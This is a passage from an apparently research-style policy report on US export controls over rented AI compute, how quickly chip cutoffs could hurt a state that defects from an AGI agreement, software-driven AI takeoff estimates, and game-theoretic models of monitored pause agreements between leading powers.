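The rule covers chips already installed. A foreign data centre that starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies needs a licence even if it bought the chips years ago. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

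Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies.

The most important exemption is for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. It applies only when the customer uses the chips for nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. This limit will be hard to enforce, because ByteDance and Alibaba both rent chips in Malaysia and also develop advanced AI models. Katten also points out that the rule appears to contradict itself, since according to its introduction, operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90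 days.

A Chinese firm can still rent chips located in the United States, because a chip that stays in an American data centre has not been exported. Carnegie notes that BIS has few powers there, even over American subsidiaries of foreign companies. This exception is large because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

### After the Shenzhen summit

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week, and China could restore its suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders were friendly in public but did not resolve the dispute over chips.

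On 1 December, after the meeting, Holland & Knight and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) both still described the rule as in force. But it remains open to bargaining. Before the deadline for existing rentals, Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, their trade truce expires on 10 January, and the period for companies to comment on the rule ends about a week after that.

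So far the rule has mostly affected companies' plans. Chinese AI companies tried to secure overseas capacity before it came out, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. This resembles the rush to stockpile memory before the HBM ban, but rented capacity is less secure than stockpiled memory because the owner can end the service. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba's computing, cancelled a $49 million land purchase and gave up its deposit.

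Some operators may respond by smuggling their chips into China. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small companies with only Chinese customers might find this more profitable than losing the business. To prevent it, the US government is increasing its export-control officers abroad from eight in 2025, only one of them in Southeast Asia, to an expected 20 by the end of 2026. Miller, the chip historian, thinks that even half-hearted enforcement would make a large difference.

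### Where the four years went

An operator can end a rental by closing the customer's account. Almost all of the delay came before any operator had to do that.

| Period | Status of Chinese rentals abroad | Length |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Controls covered shipments to China only | 12 months |
| October 2023 to January 2025 | Controls covered chips "for" Chinese firms, but officials did not apply this to rentals | 15 months |
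| January to May 2025 | Diffusion Rule published, compliance not yet due | 4 months |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | Diffusion Rule abandoned, replacement in preparation | 18 months |
| November 2026 to February 2027 | New rule in force, with time for existing rentals | 3 months |

The longest delay came after the government had dropped a rule that was two days from taking effect. BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese firm used more than half of the capacity, and has invited companies that broke it to come forward. If BIS is right, it could have stopped the largest rentals three years earlier by publishing short guidance.

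That reading is open to challenge. BIS had previously told companies that its rules did not cover providing computing power, and it supported a bill that would have given it the authority to regulate this. WilmerHale describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's powers under the 2018 export control law. A company could use this record in court, and a ruling against BIS would reopen the channel.

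The delay is therefore weak evidence of how long a cutoff takes once a government has decided on one. For most of the four years, the US government was undecided and its departments disagreed. A coalition facing an open breach of an AGI agreement would have a much clearer reason to act, though its members' cloud companies would still have customers and profits to lose.

### What a cutoff within days would need

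Operators would need to know who their customers are before a breach, because untangling the ownership of hundreds of customers afterwards would take weeks. A government planning to defect could rent through foreign subsidiaries or pay a company elsewhere to train its models. The American rule requires suppliers to collect this information, but it gives existing operators 90 days to obtain licences, which would be too long in an emergency. Host countries can also collect some evidence themselves. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

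Governments would also need clear legal authority over the rental service itself. For data centres in the United States, a president could forbid the service under sanctions law, which already bans many services to Iran. Sanctions lawyers have decades of experience with such bans, so this would be a firmer legal basis than an export rule that has to treat a change of customer as a transfer of goods. In other countries, contracts can help. Some Southeast Asian operators had already written clauses that let them stop serving Chinese customers if American controls changed, and Katten advises data centres to include rights to suspend and terminate service. If every large rental contract in member states had such a clause, an operator could act on a government notice without waiting for a court to decide who would pay damages.

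The consent of the host country matters because only its police and regulators can enter the building. Washington has tried to do without that consent by pressuring operators and their governments. An operator that ignores the rule risks fines, criminal charges and a place on a trade blacklist. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may also consider import restrictions or new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats take time, and they work less well on an operator that plans to sell its chips and disappear than on one that wants to buy the next generation. A host that had agreed to the cutoff in advance could order a data centre to disconnect a customer the same day.

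If the host country itself defected, it could keep the machines in its territory running for its own use. Foreign owners could then stop it only by disabling the chips remotely, if someone had installed the means to do so.

Operators would resist a cutoff less if someone else rented the capacity. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, largely for Chinese customers. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with about $2.5 billion of hardware and ByteDance as a major customer, wants American firms to make up at least 70% of its client base by mid-2027. A coalition could promise to take over any capacity that an operator withdrew from a defector, which would also add to the coalition's own computing power.

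A fast rental cutoff would substantially affect a defector that relied on foreign data centres as much as China does. If it rented 24% of its compute, it would lose that share on the day its accounts closed. Stopping all chip deliveries to a defector whose compute doubles every six months would take about two and a half months to produce the same shortfall. At ChinaTalk's figure of more than a third, stopping deliveries would take about four months to match the loss. In Gan's model, research would slow by 13% at the 24% share and by about 20% at ChinaTalk's.

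A careful defector would not depend on computing power rented abroad. Chinese companies rent abroad largely because they cannot buy the chips, but a member of a joint project could buy them until the day it left. It would have good reason to do the secret part of its work on machines at home and to download its models before anyone noticed. Closing accounts would work best against a small member that had never built large data centres of its own, or one that had to break out before it was ready.

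## Breakout with the computing power a defector already holds

A defector that keeps its work on its own machines loses no computing power when foreign data centres close its accounts, and a halt in chip deliveries takes months to leave it with noticeably less than it would otherwise have had. If it is already close to automating AI research, it may not need new chips. It could try to reach AGI by improving its software, which here means algorithms, training methods, data, and the tools built around a trained model. Better software lets the same chips train a stronger model or run more copies of an existing one, without any shipment that suppliers could stop.

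### The feedback loop

In their Forethought study *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) hold hardware constant, as it would be for a defector after a perfect cutoff. They imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research without people. These systems improve the software, and the improved software produces better AI systems or more of them, which do the next round of research faster.

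The automated workforce would be large from the start. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer with enough chips to train a frontier model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach millions within a few years. They estimated that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, and guessed that automated researchers would cut the doubling time to a month or two. But the first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If each copy had to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

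Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson give an example in which a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, and progress fades.

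Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third needs four and a half papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. The doublings keep getting shorter, and in theory an infinite number of them fit into eight months. Physical limits would slow progress before then, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to lie just above the level of the first automated researchers.

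They express the balance between the two forces as a returns parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Each doubling of software requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The researchers are twice as productive as they were during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

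The table applies this formula to a defector whose first doubling takes one month. Five doublings make the software 32 times as good. A defector that relied on chips instead, with its compute doubling every six months, would need two and a half years for the same increase.

| Returns (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 31 months |
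| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Just under 3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | About 2.5 months |

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r from past human work by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimates. For image recognition, the most relevant field, the median is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Because these estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training and gains in what a model can do, Eth and Davidson adjust upward, to a best guess of 1 to 4.

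Eth and Davidson cut this estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer whose hardware stays constant. All the historical gains came while computing power was growing, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. Growth may also have kept making new, easy discoveries possible, since some algorithms only work at scales nobody had tried before. With constant hardware, they put the chance of an accelerating loop at 30% to 60%, though they hesitate to give a number at all.

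The range from 0.5 to 2 is too wide to plan around. The defector needs 31 months for a 32-fold improvement at 0.5 and less than three months at 2.

Training time could slow even a strong loop. The leading models take months to train, and a defector cannot use the next generation until training finishes. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, an unlimited series of runs would take 20 months in total. If each takes 75% as long, the series would take eight months. But shorter runs use up part of the efficiency gains that would otherwise go into stronger models. Davidson separately estimated that retraining would make the time from automated research to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

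A defector that starts close to AGI might reach it before software progress runs out, even if that progress slows from the start. When r is 0.7, for example, progress slows in this way, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as much as the leading AI systems were improving in a year, counting the gains from growing hardware.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

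*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, directly estimates the time from a "superhuman coder" to three later milestones without any increase in training compute. With a superhuman coder, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has researchers, each completing tasks 30 times as fast as its best programmer.

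| Milestone | Median time after the superhuman coder | 80% range | Speed of software research compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | – | – | 5 times |
| AI that matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 4 months | 0 to 12 months | 25 times |
| AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 8 months | 2 months to about 7 years | 250 times |
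| AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 13 months | 3 months to more than 70 years | 2,000 times |

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess how long human researchers would take without AI, using a fixed supply of hardware. They give 15% odds that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole research job, and otherwise expect the first step to take about four years. They expect the next two steps to take 19 and 95 years. A simulation then shortens these times according to how much the AI available at each point speeds up the work. The 19-year step takes about four months if AI multiplies the pace of research by 25 at the start of the step and by 250 at the end.

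The multiplier for the first milestone accounts for scarce compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but they expect research as a whole to be only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. The later multipliers are harder to defend. Nobody has seen a system that could make research 250 times as fast, and in December 2025 the forecasters added a note that their numbers rely substantially on intuitive judgement. Four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of almost seven months for the first step, compared with under four months in the original forecast.

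If the forecast is right, a cutoff at the superhuman coder stage would not delay the later milestones, because the 13-month estimate is already based on no new training compute. The ban on memory sales took 18 to 21 months to hurt Huawei.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the same forecasters' earlier forecasts, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because its developers now expect AI to speed up research less before that point. A 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. A later start gives the other members more time to prepare, but it would not by itself lengthen the breakout that follows.

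The start date is also very uncertain. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a rival calculation by one of its researchers, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It reports that changing a single parameter of the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model assumes that automation never quite reaches 100%, and it does not try to predict what happens once automation is nearly complete. Its author notes that progress could then be faster than the model implies if AI developed much better judgement than people about which research to pursue.

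### Why experiments may need more chips

Critics of the software loop argue that AI research is held back by limited computing power, not a shortage of researchers. Testing an idea requires training a model with it, so a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve only through experiments, which use compute. The equation does not include researchers,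 human or automated.

As ideas get harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. They projected that the slowdown would delay models that succeed at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033.

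A cutoff is a much sharper slowdown, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. They estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, and that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. If twice as many experiments bring twice as many discoveries, a defector whose compute stopped growing on the day of the cutoff would make its algorithms about 2.2 times as efficient in the following year, and its time horizon would lengthen by a little over 40%. On the old trend, the time horizon would have more than tripled. In this model, even a defector close to its goal would slow down badly within a year.

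Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The researchers do not consider this decisive, partly because the line flattened somewhat at the top. The test also measured only the effect of compute with the algorithms held fixed, so it gives no evidence on the question that matters most for a breakout, which is whether better researchers could find better algorithms with fewer experiments. Whitfill and colleagues say they assume that better researchers could not, and that the model holds only until a software loop takes over.

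In an appendix they relax this assumption by letting human researchers contribute too. They report that labour accounts for about 67% of the research effort at OpenAI and compute for the rest. If those people were replaced with AI systems whose output grew in step with the software, r would be roughly 0.64 on constant hardware (0.67 multiplied by the 0.95 they use for the overall return to research). Each doubling would then take about 1.5 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took one month, a defector would need about 13 months for a 32-fold improvement. This estimate combines two models that were not built to fit together, but it falls within Eth and Davidson's range, near the lower end.

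The calculation assumes that labour can always replace some compute. If researchers and experiments have to grow together, like drivers and lorries, adding AI researchers without more compute soon achieves almost nothing. Economists have tried to measure which is true from the choices of AI companies, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as inconclusive.

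Eth and Davidson list several ways to work around a shortage of computing power. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could check experiments for bugs before running them, stop them once the results are clear, and focus on improvements that need little computing, such as better tools around a model.

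The strongest evidence against relying on small experiments is a finding by Gundlach and others, reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues, that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Researchers may have been finding methods that work only with large amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop improving a model once its training compute is too small to use them. A defector in that position could keep discovering better algorithms but lack the compute to benefit from them.

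### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up without outside growth in people or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. The same conditions determine whether a defector could speed up after a perfect chip cutoff.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The loop has three links. A more capable model raises research effort, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms raise the next model's score. They assume for the second link that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, because both had been growing about threefold a year. In the third link, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score.

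Suppose a model scores one point higher and this raises research effort by 10%. Efficiency eventually rises by 10% as well, and the next model gains only 0.65 points. Each round adds less than the last, so the loop fades. If one point raised research effort by 15% or more, each round would add about one point or more, and the loop would sustain itself.

Nobody has measured the first link well. For a rough figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026 Anthropic engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% a point, well under the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, which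 would lower the figure further.

The average could hide a recent change, however. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising. But their second link may set the threshold too low. Companies have been putting more compute into AI coding, and if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without faster gains in efficiency, each unit of effort yields less and the threshold is higher than 15%.

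Below the threshold, a defector's progress would slow but not stop. Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the training process until the other parts limit overall progress or the improved parts reach their own limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A spurt might still be enough for a defector that started close to its goal.

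Whether a breakout succeeds also depends on what the defector wants. AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, so the loop could speed up AI research for a while without producing much progress in messier work. The defector's AI could keep setting records in programming while falling well short of AGI in Forethought's sense. If the defector only wanted a decisive advantage in a field like hacking, this narrower progress might be enough.

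Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a research note, METR (2026). They also say they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill was also the lead author of the model that leaves out automated researchers, so he evidently treats that omission as an assumption worth exploring, not a settled fact.

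### How much AI research AI does now

A defector's position at the moment of the breach depends on how much of the research its AI can already do. The best evidence comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own work, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collect. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next in a research project with Claude's, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

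Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart OpenAI published in September 2026, in which its median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steepest part, in late July, began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

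These numbers are a better measure of how much researchers use AI than of how much faster research goes. Engineers may merge eight times as much code because code now takes less effort to write, and some of it will be code nobody would have bothered to write before. Self-reports also tend to overstate gains. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported. OpenAI's 100-fold rise is less dramatic than it sounds, because the share must have started at 1% or less.

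Outside tests of AI working alone are less impressive. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the already highly optimised program, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people.

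Both kinds of evidence go out of date quickly. METR's contestants started from a record set in March 2026, and more capable models have come out since. But judging by the published figures, AI in 2026 made human researchers considerably faster without replacing them. A defector that left a joint project at this stage would still depend on its people and on new chips for much longer than forecasts that start from a superhuman coder suggest. The other members would also have to ask whether it had taken the project's best models, because without them it would have to start from whatever it could build or buy.

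More automation also increases demand for a fixed stock of chips. Automated researchers run on the same hardware as the experiments, so any chip a defector uses to run them is unavailable for testing ideas or training the next model. OpenAI could supply its coding agents while its total compute was growing, but after a cutoff a defector would have to choose between running automated researchers and doing experiments or training.

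### Pooling the country's chips

A government can ease that choice by taking chips from everyone else. In a normal market, several companies compete, and each splits its computing power between research, training and paying customers. A state that treated AGI as an emergency could put most of that capacity into its leading project, which would then gain compute after the cutoff even though the country as a whole gained none.

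*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that putting US AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. It estimates that this alone would bring training runs of a given size forward by about a year.

Pooling chips in its leading project could hide the effects of a cutoff on a defector for about a year. If the defector's compute had been doubling every six months and pooling gave the project four times as many chips as before, the project would still be on its planned path a year after deliveries stopped. With five times as many chips, it would stay on that path for about 14 months. In Gan's model, the fourfold increase would also immediately double the project's speed.

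Berg and Ho also give a far larger figure, which does not apply to a defector under embargo. They calculate that a national project with an Apollo-sized budget could assemble 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, enough to train a model with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. But they start from about $99 billion of hardware already in the country and add roughly $230 billion a year of new purchases, which a complete cutoff would stop. Power would be less of a problem. The full project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and Berg and Ho think the government could find it by giving the project priority over other users.

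Other countries would have less computing power to pool. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside its borders by ChinaTalk's count, nearly three times what xAI owned at the end of 2025. A small member of the joint project might have few chips outside the project's own data centres. A country could not requisition its companies' chips and keep its breakout secret.

Pooling chips would also be slower and harder than the multiplication implies. The chips belong to companies that have customers to serve and could object in court. They include several incompatible models and sit in data centres that may be hundreds of kilometres apart, which makes a single large training run harder. Berg and Ho add that developers need trial runs at intermediate sizes before attempting a run many times larger than their last, which they suspect is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

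Distance between sites would slow a breakout less if it relied on automated research. Copies of an AI researcher can work in separate buildings, and thousands of small experiments can run in them, so a government could use scattered data centres for this work with little modification and save its best cluster for training. This would be a one-time gain, because the project's compute would stop growing once the government had taken over the last useful data centre. From then on, its compute would fall behind the old schedule as fast as any other defector's.

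## A breach of a pause agreement between two leading powers

Two countries that agree to pause AI development can keep buying chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the more computing power each has ready if it decides to cheat. Gan works out how this affects an agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind. The two countries freeze their models for 36 months, starting when the leader reaches the Automated Coder milestone, and continue their safety research. If one secretly resumes development, the other can respond by restarting its own programme.

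### How a follower catches up

The follower can improve its AI through its own research or by copying what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. Its rate of progress is the sum of the two:

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

F and F_B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower, on a scale where 0 is the Automated Coder and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The term before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed, a_B, and grows at the rate γ as chips accumulate, which doubles it every year. It also rises with φ, the productivity that better AI adds to research. The term after the plus sign is diffusion, through which the follower closes a fixed share, δ, of its gap to the leader each month (10.6% in Gan's calibration).

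The follower starts at about −0.058 on this scale. At that point diffusion adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research about 0.0014, so diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress. But diffusion slows as the gap closes, because less is left to copy. If the leader halts and the follower does not, the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

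Gan calls those 12 months the catch-up time, the time a cheating follower needs to match a leader that has stopped. The implementation delay is the time the leader needs to act after discovering the cheating. The catch-up time minus this delay is the response window, the period in which the leader can discover the cheating and still act before the follower catches up.

The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. After a year of waiting, the follower has four times as many chips, so its own research would start at twice the speed, and the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months. After two years it is 5.74 months. An inspector who compared only the two countries' models would miss this, because the gap between them stays the same. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls the idle chips that build up under an international agreement "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff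 if the agreement collapses.

More chips may also make cheating easier to hide. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan calculates that a lab starting a year late could repeat the full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. By the same formula, a lab starting two years late would need about 3%. Inspectors looking for a secret programme would then have to find a much smaller share of the country's chips.

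### Why cooperation ends in month 18.9

With Gan's payoffs, a country complies if cheating has at least a 32% chance of bringing a timely response. How much monitoring this takes depends on the window. If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they detect it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a rate of about 0.032 a month is enough, or one detection every 31 months on average. With a six-month window, the rate must be twice as high.

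Monitoring at a rate of m a month reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each of them than an open race, so neither will give up more than that for monitoring. That limits the rate to about 0.056 a month, and at that rate a window shorter than 6.89 months gives too small a chance of detection to deter cheating. If the leader can restart immediately, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but each country would lose more from it than it gains from the agreement.

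If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold with a window as short as 3.45 months. Cooperation would then last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would need a window of almost 14 months and could not begin.

Deterring a country from cheating takes much less monitoring than stopping it. At the 32% threshold, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting that to one in ten would take about six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. Gan's dates therefore apply to governments that weigh costs and benefits as the game assumes, and offer little protection against one that badly misjudges its chances.

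### What the dates depend on

These numbers describe a scenario, and several of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan also took the 18-month takeoff and 75% risk of catastrophe from the project, which offered them only as an example. Gan chose the monitoring cost and the payoffs for illustration.

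The table shows how far the end date moves when one input changes.

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
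| Full-speed takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Diffusion provides 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| The leader would get 55% of the control after a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The length of the takeoff, which forecasters disagree about widely, hardly matters, but the similarity of the two countries matters a great deal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because its own research does not fade as the gap closes. If the two countries are also level in capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day and the window is zero. An agreement between equals can work only if a short lead is useless to the country that gains it. If a country that cheats needs a lead worth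 12 months of full-speed progress to win, cooperation holds until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it never holds.

Safety research extends the agreement by making cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so both countries will spend more on monitoring. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size, which depends on applying a simulated 32% cut in risk to a number Gan chose for the game.

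The growth rate of compute is the easiest input to check against data. Gan bases the six-month doubling on the compute that developers use to train models, but the clock depends on the total stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, or doubling every ten or eleven months. At that rate, and with the same initial catch-up time of 12 months, cooperation in Gan's equation would last until roughly month 30. One company is a weak guide to a country, but if OpenAI's growth rate is typical, the clock runs much more slowly than in the main scenario.

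A chip cutoff works by stopping the compute growth that makes a pause fragile, so slower growth would also weaken the cutoff. Half a year after deliveries stop, a country growing at OpenAI's rate would be only about a third below its planned level, instead of half.

### If the response is a chip cutoff

Gan considers only a restart, not a chip cutoff, so the calculations from here on are extensions of the paper's model unless the text credits them to the paper.

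The simplest way to include a cutoff is to treat its denial lag, the time it takes to cause a material loss, as the implementation delay. The catch-up time at the start of the pause is 12 months and the agreement needs a window of at least 6.89 months, so a lag of more than 5.1 months would rule out cooperation from the start. A defector whose compute normally doubles every six months would be 29% short after three months without deliveries. If that counts as a material loss, cooperation would hold until about month 7. If the loss has to reach 50%, the lag is six months and the agreement cannot start. The ban on memory sales took 18 to 21 months to hurt Huawei, which is longer than the follower's entire catch-up time, so even perfect monitoring would not make that kind of cutoff a deterrent.

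Even this analysis overstates how well cutoffs work, because Gan assumes that a timely response restores the leader's position. Restarting research can do that if the leader is still ahead, because the follower's research is so slow that the leader needs less than 1% of its compute for capability research to stay ahead. But if the leader cuts off chips and stays paused, the follower can keep using all the chips it already has, so it still catches up, but later.

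The next table shows how much later, assuming a perfect cutoff freezes the defector's compute on the day the cheating begins.

| Defector and date of the breach | Months needed if deliveries continue | Months needed if deliveries stop that day |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, start of the pause | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| Follower, after 12 months | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| Follower, after 24 months | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Follower with the leader's compute, start of the pause | 4.4 | 5.1 |
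| Country level with the leader completing the whole takeoff, start of the pause | 18.0 | 31.7 |
| The same country, after 24 months | 6.5 | 7.9 |

In the main scenario, a perfect cutoff delays the follower by about three months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, and by less than one month if it begins two years in. The faster the follower catches up, the fewer deliveries there are to block. A real cutoff can't begin until someone discovers the cheating. If the cheating begins at the start of the pause and discovery takes three months, the follower catches up in about 14 months, compared with 15 under a perfect cutoff. If discovery takes six months, it catches up in about 13.

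The last two rows are closer to the case of a defector from a joint project, which would probably leave with the project's models and so have no catching up to do. If it broke away at the Automated Coder and its partners stopped deliveries at once, its takeoff would last almost 32 months instead of 18. That is far longer than the 13 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for a similar stretch without new training compute. The difference comes mainly from different estimates of how much AI would speed up research when chips are fixed. If the project had paused for two years while its members kept buying chips, the same cutoff would add only about six weeks.

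An agreement could avoid much of this problem by limiting chip purchases during the pause. In Gan's equation, the catch-up time falls only because the follower's research capacity grows. If neither country added chips, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months however long the pause lasted. But both countries would have to give up the income from serving more customers, and inspectors would have to count chips reliably.

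The leader can impose a cutoff without resuming dangerous research, which is its one advantage over a restart. Gan shows why this could matter. The catastrophe risks in the game are much lower than those in the simulated takeoff, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. At an 80% risk, the leader would do better to let the follower cheat than to join the race. The follower could work this out, so the threat to restart would not deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

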